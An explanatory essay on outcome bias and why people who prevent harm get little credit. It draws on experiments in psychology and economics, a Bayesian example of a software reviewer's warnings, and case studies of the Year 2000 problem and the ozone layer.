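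The odds affected the ratings mainly after a flood, when participants judged the manager who had gambled against the odds more harshly. When the skies cleared, they rated the reckless manager about as highly as the sensible one. In the first study, 85 business students gave the highest rating to the decision of a manager who held the water despite a four in five chance of more rain and avoided a flood. Mowen calls this a "hero effect", though the statistical evidence for it was weak.

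These figures probably overstate how much a neutral evaluator would rely on results, because a flood in the story also destroyed the participant's own home. They are still relevant to prevention, because the manager had refused to take the precaution of releasing the water. A manager who wrongly skips a precaution may lose no reputation until the harm occurs. Mowen did not test a manager who released the water, flooded 300 homes and then saw the skies clear, which would have matched the position of an adviser whose warning people heeded.

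### Professionals and real stakes

Expertise does not remove the effect. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. They wrote a second version of each case that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw one version of each case and did not know the purpose of the study. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The severity of the injury significantly affected ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs.

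The cases came from a project on claims against anaesthetists. APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* explains that the project had relied on independent reviewers to judge whether substandard care contributed to the harm, so the finding cast doubt on the project's own method. The finding is not quite outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's strict sense, because the reviewers lacked some of the facts the original anaesthetist had, and a worse injury might reasonably suggest a worse mistake that the notes left out. Every version also ended in some injury, so the study shows how severity affects blame but not how much credit a doctor gets when nothing happens.

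In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) removed any such doubt about hidden facts. A principal would win $6 if a die landed on a winning number. The principal started with one winning number, and an agent could buy up to four more for the principal at 50 cents each. The principal saw exactly how many the agent had bought, and could then take up to $4 from the agent's earnings, paying 25 cents for each dollar taken.

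Principals could see how many numbers the agent had bought, so the die roll told them nothing more about the agent's effort. Yet they took $0.67 less from an agent after a win than after a loss. Each extra number bought reduced the punishment by $0.36, so a lucky roll reduced it by almost as much as two extra numbers. When principals had to decide before seeing the roll, each extra number reduced the punishment by $0.57. The paper's introduction describes punishment as twice as responsive to effort in this case, but the estimated response is 58% larger, and the evidence for a difference is only moderate (p = 0.08).

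Principals did not try to protect themselves from the bias. When they could choose whether to see the roll before deciding, nearly 90% looked if it was free, and 30% looked even when it cost 25 cents. Agents understood the situation better. When they controlled the information, they showed principals 85% of winning rolls and 46% of losing ones.

The economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price studied outcome bias in the decisions of professional basketball coaches. A one-point win and a one-point loss are almost the same evidence of how well a team played. Their paper, *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the game was close or they had expected to lose. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, the study used data from more than 20,000 games, and coaches were 17%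 more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

Coaches even reacted to their opponents' luck at free throws, which their own players cannot defend against. Dawn's *Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose* (2014) reports that a coach was half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up if the opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%. The effect is small, but BYU News' *moral victories might spare you losing again* attributes about one extra loss per team each season to all the overreactions combined. An earlier paper by the same economists, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), found a similar pattern among professional football coaches, who revised their attacking strategy even when the defence was at fault.

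The coaches were judging their own decisions, and Baron and Hershey had not tested how people do that. Some coaches may have known that a close loss meant little and changed the line-up anyway to satisfy the owner or the fans. In that case, the outcome bias was partly in how the owner or the fans judged the coach.

### Why results carry so much weight

Baron and Hershey suggested that a result draws attention to the arguments that fit it. When a patient dies in surgery, for example, the risk of death seems a stronger reason not to operate. They tested this by asking participants to rate the importance of such arguments. Good results made the arguments in favour seem more important for operations that a physician had chosen. Results had no clear effect for the same operations chosen by the patient, or for the X-ray, and Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference. In the gambling experiment,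 the person's own result changed how important the arguments seemed, but the foregone result did not. Attention to arguments is therefore at best a partial explanation, and there is little evidence that it explains the effect of the foregone result, which matters most to preventive advice.

People may also overextend a useful rule. They rarely know everything a decision maker knew, so a bad result is often a sign of a bad decision, and they may keep using that rule even when they have all the facts. Most participants in the 2023 replication believed that results should count, which fits this explanation.

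Gurdal and colleagues give an economic version of the same idea. An employer who cannot see how hard someone works has good reason to pay for results, because this encourages effort. When agents can research a lottery before choosing, a rejected lottery that loses is a sign of careful research. Principals may carry the habit of paying for results into an experiment where no research is possible. The theory correctly predicts which agents get more money, but its simplest form predicts that an agent whose rejected lottery won will get nothing, and principals gave such agents about $8.30.

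Disappointment explains less of outcome bias than one might expect. A principal in a bad mood should give less to everyone, but principals who saw the rejected lottery win gave less to their own agent and $1.83 more to the other one. Brownback and Kuhn also recruited people online who had no stake in the die roll, and so no reason to be disappointed, and who had to pay from their own small allowance to punish an agent. They took $0.28 less from the agent after a win, and $0.20 less for each extra number the agent had bought, so a lucky roll counted as much as 1.4 extra numbers.

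Luck may also change what people believe about a person's character. Some of Baron and Hershey's participants said so, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Brownback and Kuhn tested this by showing another 100 people an agent's purchase and the roll, and paying them to guess how many numbers that agent bought on average over the whole session. A winning roll raised the guess by 0.16, while seeing the agent buy one more number raised it by 0.46. The roll therefore affected beliefs about as much as a third of an extra number did, but it affected punishment as much as 1.4 extra numbers did.

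Brownback and Kuhn conclude that biased beliefs help drive outcome bias, but their figures suggest that beliefs account for only about a quarter of it, at least among people with no stake in the result. Aiyer and colleagues found that participants who read that the operation had succeeded were somewhat more inclined to think that most people would have chosen it. This explained around 15% of the effect in an unplanned analysis. The overextended rule is the most plausible explanation for much of the rest, but none of these experiments isolates it.

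## What can be inferred when nothing goes wrong

Assuming that bad results come from bad decisions helps evaluators judge well in many settings. The assumption fails for preventive advice that people followed, because the result is then almost the same whether the adviser was right or wrong.

### When results are good evidence

Suppose one engineer in five is careless. Releases by careless engineers fail 20% of the time, and releases by careful engineers fail 5% of the time. If 100 engineers make one release each, the 20 careless ones will have four failures on average, and so will the 80 careful ones. A manager who knows only that an engineer's release failed should raise the probability that the engineer is careless from 20% to 50%. After a release without problems, the probability should fall only from 20% to about 17%. Failure is the more informative result, which may be why, as Baron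 and Hershey remark, we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

Over a longer period, results can reveal skill even if nobody can say what the skill consists of. After 20 releases, a careless engineer will have had four failures on average and a careful one will have had one.

Judging by results also makes excuses less useful. An engineer who skipped a test can blame bad luck for a failure, and so can an engineer who did everything right. Baron and Hershey think results are an especially useful guide when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. They also defend a general rule of punishing people more for worse harm, because the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent the person was. Even when an evaluator knows exactly what the decision maker knew, keeping to the rule might set a clearer precedent for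 others. But this last argument is about the effects of punishment, and it doesn't show that an unlucky decision was a bad one.

People seem to rely less on results when they have better evidence of how good a judgement was. Fisher and colleagues studied performance appraisal using a bankruptcy prediction task, and found that knowing the outcome had less effect on evaluators who could observe how the person had reached the prediction.

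Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when it is justified to judge a decision by its outcome. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, summarises their criticism as a complaint that research on the subject had failed to show a bias. The complaint does not apply to Hershey and Baron's own experiments, in which evaluators had every relevant fact that the decision maker had.

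Lipshitz replied that the criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of concluding that it must have rained because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet. He also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether those people are biased.

The example of the engineers suggests that the first objection goes too far. Half of the failures came from careful engineers, so a manager would be wrong to treat a failure as proof of carelessness, but could correctly raise the probability that the engineer was careless from 20% to 50%. Lipshitz's second point is harder to dispute, but it doesn't help us judge whether an evaluator treated an adviser fairly. For that, we need to know how far the evaluator's opinion should have moved.

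Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, compared how likely people judged it, after a bad outcome, that an auditor had been negligent with how likely they should have judged it given their own earlier beliefs. People overreacted to the outcome when the correct probability was fairly low and underreacted when it was fairly high. If the same is true of other advisers, evaluators are most unfair after a failure to those they had good reason to trust.

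### How much a quiet release should change

The calculation about careless engineers uses Bayes' rule, a formula for how much evidence should change a belief. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than another. If the evidence is equally likely under both, the belief should stay the same.

Take the software reviewer again, who says that a release has a 20% chance of failing. A sceptic says that the chance is only 1%. The manager has no idea which of them is right and gives each a probability of 50%. Call the probability that the reviewer is right the manager's trust in the reviewer. The fix removes 95% of the risk in either case, so it cuts 20% to 1%, or 1% to 0.05%. If T is the manager's trust before the release, Bayes' rule gives

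new trust = T × R / (T × R + (1 − T) × S)

where R is the probability of the observed result if the reviewer is right, and S is its probability if the sceptic is right. For a fixed release that does not fail,

new trust = 0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.9995) = 49.8%

The same formula covers the other three cases:

| What the manager sees | Probability if the reviewer is right | Probability if the sceptic is right | Trust afterwards |
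|---|---|---|---|
| Fix made, no failure | 99% | 99.95% | 49.8% |
| Fix made, failure | 1% | 0.05% | 95.2% |
| No fix, no failure | 80% | 99% | 44.7% |
| No fix, failure | 20% | 1% | 95.2% |

If a team fixes a problem that a reviewer warned about, a release without incident should barely change the manager's opinion of the reviewer. If the team doesn't fix it and the release still goes well, that is evidence against the reviewer, though a single release is only weak evidence.

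The second row is odd. If the fix removes the same share of the risk whoever is right, a failure despite the fix supports the reviewer as strongly as a failure without it. A manager with outcome bias would mark the reviewer down for exactly this event. (In practice the manager might also start to doubt the fix, which would weaken the evidence about the risk.)

### Ten quiet releases

Now suppose the reviewer gives ten such warnings, the team makes all ten fixes, and nothing fails. The odds, meaning the probability that the reviewer is right divided by the probability that the sceptic is right, start at 1. Each release without a failure after a fix multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.9995, or about 0.99. After ten releases the odds are about 0.91, so the probability that the reviewer is right has fallen from 50% to about 48%.

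A manager who has forgotten the fixes will multiply the odds by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, after each quiet release. After ten releases the odds are 0.12 and trust is about 11%. This can happen without hindsight bias or outcome bias. The manager's arithmetic is correct, but it applies to ten releases without fixes. With fixes, about 223 quiet releases would be needed to justify the same loss of trust.

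These figures assume that, once we know who is right, the result of one release doesn't affect the chances of the next. They also assume that either the reviewer's 20% or the sceptic's 1% is right for all ten releases. If the reviewer could be right about some releases and wrong about others, a quiet release would reveal less about the next one, and trust in the next warning would stay closer to 50%. The example also leaves out the possibility that the true risk lies between 1% and 20%.

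The manager must also know how well the fix works. A manager who remembers all ten fixes but thinks they did nothing will also arrive at 11%.

The difference between 48% and 11% trust in the reviewer is large enough to change what the team does. A fix that costs $20,000 and removes 95% of the risk of a $500,000 failure pays for itself if the risk is above about 4.2%. (The 5% threshold worked out earlier was for a fix that always leaves a 1% risk.) With the reviewer at 20% and the sceptic at 1%, the manager's overall estimate passes 4.2% when trust is above about 17%. A manager who updates correctly will still be paying for fixes after ten quiet releases, but one who forgets the fixes will fall below 17% after the eighth and stop. If the reviewer is right, the next release then has a 20% chance of failing. A failure would cost $500,000 and raise the manager's trust from 15% to 78%.

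### The needless alarmist

Bayes' rule gives just as little support to a reviewer who cites ten trouble-free releases as proof of good advice. A trouble-free release after a fix is slightly more likely if the sceptic is right, so it can't count in the reviewer's favour.

An alarmist can be expensive for anyone who pays for precautions. Suppose one always says the risk is 20% when it is 1%. Each fix then costs $20,000 and saves an average of $4,750. The releases stay quiet, as they would for a real expert. After 100 quiet releases, even a manager who updates perfectly will still see a 28% chance that the alarmist is a real expert. It will take 167 for that chance to fall below 17%, the point at which the manager stops paying. By then the team will have spent $3.34 million on fixes worth about $0.8 million.

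If a reviewer's 20% figure was correct, there would be an 81% chance of at least one failure over those 167 releases. That failure would be the best available evidence that the warnings were sound, but few experts would want to rely on a failure in a performance review.

So neither side can win the argument by pointing out that nothing happened. The manager needs other evidence, either from similar systems that nobody fixed or from examining the fault itself. Organisations can set up such comparisons deliberately, but sometimes past events provide them.

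### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending on checking and repairing them before 2000 range from $300 billion to $500 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, soon became a "punch line" (Uenuma, 2019, *20 Years Later, the Y2K bug seems like a joke*).

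Two of the most detailed accounts come from people who had taken sides. The economist John Quiggin had published sceptical articles in 1999, and he concludes in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. The software engineer Martyn Thomas had led international work on the problem at the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, and he argues in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the repairs prevented thousands of failures.

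Quiggin's best evidence is what happened to those who prepared little, because people had predicted trouble for them. In September 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*, a US Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries. In November, a British body called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Italy's official Y2K body had first met only that February, and the country repaired only critical systems. Yet Italy had no serious trouble. Small businesses and schools that had done little also had few or no problems. There were a great many such cases, and they appear to belong in the "no fix, no failure" row of the table.

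In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem called the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and suggested several explanations. Countries that were behind may have done a lot of work in the last two months of 1999. Multinational companies had repaired their own facilities and pushed their host countries to prepare. Some organisations had switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby, and many had set their computers' clocks back. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that governments in Italy and Spain were less publicly active than those in Britain and the United States, but that their large corporations did not ignore the problem.

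If Italy also did some Y2K repair, its comparison with the United States is between less repair and more, and the lack of major problems in Italy is weaker evidence against the warnings. Thomas quotes figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which used telephone lines as a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had. Spending in 1999 was about $195 per line in the United States and $97 in Italy. Italy had clearly done some repair, though these figures probably understate the gap, because the United States had been spending heavily for years before 1999 and Italy started late.

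Late starters also benefited from other people's work. Suppliers had already corrected much of their software and equipment. The cost of repairs, which was $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, fell to a few pennies as automatic tools improved.

Quiggin doesn't accept these explanations. He says that computers were everywhere in Italy, and that the countries that relied most on old mainframes should have suffered most. If borrowed tools were enough, the painstaking inspection of individual devices was unnecessary, and Australia could have waited and borrowed the tools too. This is a strong argument about Australia, but someone had to develop the tools first.

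Quiggin is more convincing about small businesses. The US president's council on Y2K said that few failures were reported because firms rarely report faults they fix quickly. In surveys before the New Year, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. As he points out, this means most small firms could wait for something to break and then repair it.

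### What the repairers found

Before 2000, engineers could set an unrepaired system's clock forward and watch what it did, which comes close to seeing what would have happened without the repair. Evaluators of preventive advice seldom get such evidence. Thomas reports that when a Swedish nuclear utility tried this in mid-1998, the reactor's computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Chrysler tried it at an assembly plant in 1997, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Britain's defence ministry found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. BP Exploration told its consultants that finding one error on its oil platforms had justified its whole Y2K programme.

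These faults were real, and the quiet New Year is not evidence against that. But a list of striking discoveries doesn't show how common such faults were or how much harm they would have done. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts had expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, to fail. According to the Senate committee, tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Some faults would also have been expensive but not dangerous. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns among the problems that occurred around the New Year, and none led to a disaster.

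Waiting for something to break works only if people notice the failure. A less visible failure did more damage when a computer system used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate women's dates of birth in January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Staff discovered the error only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition.

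Some repairs also caused failures, a possibility the software example left out. Because of a faulty Y2K fix, the Pentagon lost all its ability to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and most of it for several days.

The evidence suggests that repairing critical systems was worthwhile and that many other repairs could have waited, though how much money waiting would have saved is unknown. Quiggin complains that Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and then published a 17-page report with no comparison of costs and benefits. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* found in 2009 that no government, private or academic body had looked into the matter since the Senate committee, whose report had avoided any deep inquiry into whether the money was well spent.

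Whether the spending was a good decision at the time is a separate question. The Senate committee defended it with testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999, before the reassuring chip tests. Quiggin replies that the evidence was decisive by mid-1999, because the consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999 and nobody had reported the failure of a critical system. But organisations had probably first repaired the systems that would need to handle dates in 2000 soonest. If so, these repairs partly explain the lack of failures in 1999, and Quiggin's argument has the same weakness as the forgetful manager's.

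Quiggin writes that people who called for comprehensive Y2K repairs ran little risk, because they could always attribute the absence of problems to the repairs. Those who wanted to wait would have been blamed for any serious failure. In a later article, *Y2K*, Quiggin looks back on the New Year and observes that "everyone claimed victory".

### The ozone layer

Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* mentions a critic who called the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer exaggerated because the disaster never happened. The article uses "prophet's paradox" for the general pattern that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterwards.

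In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and air conditioners, could release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it would destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to restrict CFCs and similar chemicals, and later amendments ended most production.

There is only one atmosphere, so it has no equivalent of Italy for comparison. However, scientists can measure the ozone-destroying chemicals as well as the harm. NASA Earth Observatory compares measured levels of these chemicals with two predictions. The levels have followed the path predicted with restrictions, not the steady rise predicted without them. This shows that the cause of the danger changed as intended, which a manager can't see by looking at a quiet software release.

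Some harm did occur. By about 2009, the ozone layer had thinned by 5 to 6% at middle latitudes, with some recovery in the most recent years, and the largest recorded hole over Antarctica had appeared in 2006. These losses are evidence against the view that CFCs were harmless.

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) estimated the harm that regulation prevented. They simulated a world that never regulated CFCs, assuming that production grew by 3% a year from 1974. Their model combined atmospheric chemistry with temperatures and winds, because ozone loss changes temperatures and winds, which then affect how fast more ozone is lost. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Over the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere stayed constant until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing within five years.

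Live Science's *Earth's Future* reports that the midday summer sun in the simulated world's mid-latitude cities could cause a noticeable sunburn in about ten minutes, even before the tropical ozone collapsed. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled at middle latitudes in the northern summer. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021) reports a later Nature study that found the treaty has helped to limit global warming.

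We can be more confident in the model than in a guess about what a software release might have done. When Newman and colleagues ran the model with the real history of emissions, its results agreed well with observed ozone and chlorine, although it simulated slightly too much ozone overall and winds around the South Pole that were too cold and lasted too long. A second, simpler model with different chemistry and dynamics produced similar results for the unregulated world.

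The assumed growth rate is harder to judge. A rate of 3% a year was cautious by the standards of the time, since CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year up to 1974. A 1996 simulation assumed growth of about 5–7% and produced a 10% loss of ozone by 1999. But the 2009 scenario assumes that people would keep increasing production for 91 years while the ozone layer disappeared. Newman and colleagues accept that nobody can predict how high concentrations would have risen, and offer their simulation as a range of levels to choose from.

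People would probably have cut back on the chemicals once the damage became obvious, so the 67% figure is a better estimate of what unrestrained use would have done than of what the 1987 treaty prevented. The damage would still have continued long after a late response, because the chemicals take decades to clear. Even with the restrictions, NASA Earth Observatory expects the chemicals to approach pre-industrial levels only around 2064.

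## Why harm that did not happen earns little credit

Scientists simulated a world with unregulated CFCs to study a harm that never happened, but most evaluators have no reason to look for such harms. A manager may remember the original risk correctly and know that results can mislead, yet still give a reviewer little credit for averting a failure because nothing brings that failure to mind.

### Noticing what is missing

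People learn more easily from the presence of something than from its absence, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Tufts University's *CONCEPTS* describes a classroom demonstration in which students see pairs of number displays and must work out which one is correct, with feedback after every choice. The vast majority find the rule within ten trials when the correct display is the one with a particular feature, such as the digit 4, but almost nobody finds it within 20 when the correct display is the one without that feature.

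A controlled experiment also supports this. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature in Feature-Positive and Feature-Negative*, McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986) gave adults cards with letters on them. The clue was a pair of matching letters on one side of the card. People for whom the match marked the correct answer solved the task in significantly fewer trials than people for whom it marked the wrong one.

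The effect extends to what people learn from their own behaviour. In *The feature-positive effect in the self-perception process* (1982), 52 people rated how funny cartoons were after responding to either the funny ones or the unfunny ones. Their ratings fitted the prediction that people infer more about their opinions from what they did than from what they didn't do.

One explanation is that nobody can perceive an absence directly. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* points out that to conclude something is absent, a person must assume they would have noticed it if it were there. This inference takes extra work even in simple tasks, and people report the absence of a faint signal more slowly than its presence.

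A software release without a failure is striking only to a manager who expected one, and few would expect one at a 20% risk. A manager who accepts the 20% figure would need to see about 14 such releases in a row before the chance of that run without fixes fell below 5%, and would be impressed only if they were keeping count.

People can take missing information into account if something points to it. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* describes a standard method, in which shoppers rate every attribute of a product, including those missing from its description, before saying whether they would buy it. A manager who receives an invoice for a fix gets no such reminder of the failure that might have happened without it.

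### Asking what would have happened

When a release fails, the team is likely to ask what would have happened if they had made the fix, which reminds them of the reviewer's warning. If they made the fix and the release went well, someone would have to ask what would have happened without it to see what the warning prevented. *A Theory of Moral Praise* (Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro, 2020) reviews evidence that bad events prompt more of this counterfactual thinking than good ones. Bad events also make people think harder about causes.

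They also report that prompting people to think about causes increased their praise for whoever was responsible but did not change their blame. This suggests that people already think about causes when something goes wrong, but need prompting to do so when something goes right. However, the review bases this on a single 1988 study by Bohner and colleagues, which looked at success and failure at a task.

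A release in which nothing goes wrong is an even weaker prompt than the successes in such research, because a success is at least an event. Nobody learns what would have happened under the other choice, whereas people in the gambling experiments on outcome bias did.

### Praise is not the reverse of blame

Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro found 22 published papers that compared praise and blame, and 20 of them reported differences. In particular, people respond more to the amount of harm when they blame than to the amount of benefit when they praise. If this holds for advisers, preventing a $5 million failure may bring an adviser little more credit than preventing a $500,000 one, while missing the larger failure would bring much more blame than missing the smaller one.

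Anderson and colleagues think people judge blame and praise differently because mistakes in blame do more harm. Blaming the wrong person can cause resentment or retaliation, so people check the details first. Praising the wrong person does little damage, and people mainly want to know whether someone would make a good partner. When deciding whether to praise someone, they look less at exactly what the person caused and more at the person's motives, and may withhold praise for even a very generous act if it seems self-interested. A consultant who warns of a fault and also sells the repair can be suspected of self-interest, however sound the warning.

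The review covers moral praise, such as praise for helping a stranger, but not praise for achievement. Professional credit includes both, so the comparison is approximate.

One of the differences favours preventive advice. Participants in one study read about a runaway cart. They blamed a person who stepped out of its way, so that it hit others, more than a person who failed to jump in front of it. But they praised someone who jumped in front of the cart about as much as someone who was already in its path and stayed there. Advice to hold back a release therefore need not lose credit just because it recommends doing nothing, although everyone in the story could see the cart coming, and the harm from a release may not be so visible.

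People also praise helpers more when the situation is more emotional. *Anticipated emotions shape moral praise and character judgments of helpers* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports four studies by Amormino, Mercier and Inbar. In the first, 284 people each rated ten of 20 helping scenarios, and this pattern held even after the researchers allowed for how much good the help seemed to do. In the fourth, with 958 people, some participants read that the helper had a brain condition that made them unemotional and reliant on rational calculation. These participants praised the helper less and thought less of the helper's character.

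A reviewer who multiplies 20% by $500,000 and recommends a fix looks much like the unemotional helper, unlike an engineer who gets up at three in the morning to restart a crashed system. The scenarios did not compare prevention with rescue, so applying them here is a guess.

### When prevention is someone's job

Preventing harm is often what an expert is paid to do, and people reserve most of their praise for acts that nobody had to perform. Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024), in *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*, asked 150 Americans to name one action that was a duty and one that went beyond duty, and then to rate both on scales from 1 to 7:

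| | Duty | Beyond duty |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for doing it | 3.84 | 5.53 |
| Blame for not doing it | 4.81 | 3.26 |

In the paper's example, people would probably regard saving a life as beyond the duty of an engineer but not of a physician. By the same logic, a reviewer whose job is to catch faulty releases can expect moderate praise for catching one and rather more blame for missing one, while a salesperson who happened to spot the same fault would be praised highly.

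This is partly fair. The reviewer is already paid to find faults, and praise may reasonably go to people who had no other reason to act. It becomes a problem when an organisation uses praise to measure how much someone contributed, because the reviewer's fix saved as much money as the salesperson's would have.

Praising the reviewer more could also suggest that warnings are unusual. In one of the later studies, participants read about behaviour in an unfamiliar foreign country and inferred that an act was less common and less expected when people there praised it than when nobody mentioned it. In further studies, such inferences led participants to predict that someone would be less likely to do the praised act. Yet when the researchers asked 100 people about praise in general, the respondents expected it to encourage a behaviour. A company that praises one warning lavishly might therefore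 give new staff the impression that warnings are optional, although the studies measured predictions about other people, not what anyone went on to do.

### Preventing compared with curing

Few experiments directly compare the credit people give for preventing a problem with the credit they give for solving it. The closest is *Prevention praised, cure preferred* (Meertens, Van de Gaar and colleagues, 2013), in which 82 passengers on Dutch trains read about a fictional Professor Lytgens. Some read that he had developed a course that helped smokers quit, and others that he had developed an operation for lung cancer patients whom surgeons could not previously help. A second study, with 122 people online, replaced the course with an anti-smoking pill, in case people simply think more highly of medicine than of behavioural science.

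| | Prevention | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person treated | €375 | €3,750 |
| People treated for each life saved | 40 | 4 |
| Cost per life saved | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Appreciation from 1 to 5, first study | 3.18 | 3.77 |
| Appreciation from 1 to 5, second study | 3.31 | 3.76 |
| Share of cost insurance should cover, first study | 47% | 63% |
| Share of cost insurance should cover, second study | 56% | 78% |

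The appreciation score averaged eight questions, including whether the professor deserved a pay rise, a promotion and a Nobel Prize. The gaps are large, at about 1.2 and 0.8 standard deviations, but the samples were small.

The text told these participants that for every 1,000 people who took the course or the pill, 25 would otherwise have died of lung cancer, so they did not have to guess how many deaths had been prevented. They were still less willing to agree that the professor and his team were the people saving lives, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale in each study. So even an evaluator who knew exactly how many failures a reviewer had averted might give the reviewer less credit than someone who repaired the same number.

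Meertens and colleagues found that people thought it more necessary to introduce the operation than the course, and that this perceived urgency explained part of the gap in both studies. The share of people who benefit may also matter. The operation saves one patient in four, while the course saves one participant in 40. The other 39 would have avoided dying of lung cancer anyway or will die of it regardless. The two interventions could not have the same share of beneficiaries and the same cost per life saved, and the paper accepts that such differences may explain some of the preference. The software fix has the same disadvantage, since 80 of every 100 fixes are unnecessary.

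When participants had to say which of the two they would rather fund, their preference reversed in favour of prevention, with average answers of 2.68 and 2.55 on a five-point scale where scores below 3 favoured prevention. Meertens and colleagues describe a similar reversal in research by Corso and colleagues on food poisoning. People who considered one programme at a time were willing to pay far more for treatment than for prevention, but over 70% of the same participants chose prevention when comparing the two at equal cost and with equal numbers of lives saved.

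A manager who appraises the reviewer and the emergency engineer together might therefore treat the reviewer more fairly than one who appraises them separately. The evidence for this is indirect, because participants who made the comparison were dividing money between treatments rather than credit between people.

People do not always rank fixing a mistake above preventing it. *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice* (Rude and Shaddy, 2024) reports six experiments with 3,484 American adults. In the first, participants chose which of a policy's two mistakes to prevent or, if both had already happened, which to fix. When the policy was a punishment, 60% chose to prevent guilty people from escaping it, but 29% chose to fix that mistake afterwards. When the policy was a reward, 54% chose to prevent deserving people from missing out, and 82% chose to fix that mistake afterwards.

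Rude and Shaddy conclude that people think it more important to prevent criminals from escaping justice than to catch them later, and more important to correct a wrongful conviction than to prevent one. They suggest that innocent victims become more vivid once the mistake has happened, but the differences in vividness they measured explained only 4–5% of the effect. Each participant chose between two mistakes, never between preventing a mistake and fixing it, so an increase in one mistake's importance automatically lowered the other's. The experiments are good evidence that people's priorities change after the event, but weaker evidence about how much people value prevention overall.

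*Preferences for Prevention* (2023) reports that people support inefficient spending on preventing disasters because they assume that an expensive problem must have an expensive solution. People can do this and still give too little credit to those who prevent harm. For example, a team can overpay for a fix while it is frightened, then resent the reviewer once the danger has passed.

### Near misses

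Sometimes luck, rather than a precaution, prevents harm. A near miss is an event that could well have ended in harm but by chance did not. In *Close encounters*, Dillon gives the examples of a house saved from a mudslide by a random pattern of trees and of a hurricane that weakens just before it hits a city.

If a reviewer correctly estimates that a release has a 20% chance of failing and the team ignores the warning, the release will still stay up four times in five. Each time, the warning is a false alarm because the failure didn't occur, and the release is a near miss because only luck prevented it. A manager who sees a false alarm will trust the reviewer less, while one who sees a near miss will probably make the next fix the reviewer recommends.

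In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people judge a near miss as a success or a failure. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and gave the manager who failed a significantly different rating from both. Even the NASA staff, whose organisation depends on managing risk, treated the near miss as a success.

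In one experiment, according to the *Electronic Companion* to Dillon and Tinsley's paper (2008), everyone saw the same data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with the near-miss information then chose riskier options than people without it.

Such a change could be sensible if the near misses had taught people that failure was less likely, just as a release that goes smoothly without a fix is weak evidence against the reviewer. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that it was not the main one, because participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They speculate that people form the feeling by association and the estimate by following rules.

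This matters for the reviewer because a manager who repeats the 20% figure accurately would pass any test for hindsight bias but could still act as though the danger were small.

### A disaster avoided or a disaster that almost happened

How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took greater risks. Dillon calls these resilient near misses, because the lack of damage makes a house or city seem able to cope. In a vulnerable near miss, people notice how close the harm came and see a disaster that almost happened. They are then more likely to protect themselves against the next hazard than people who notice only that no harm occurred.

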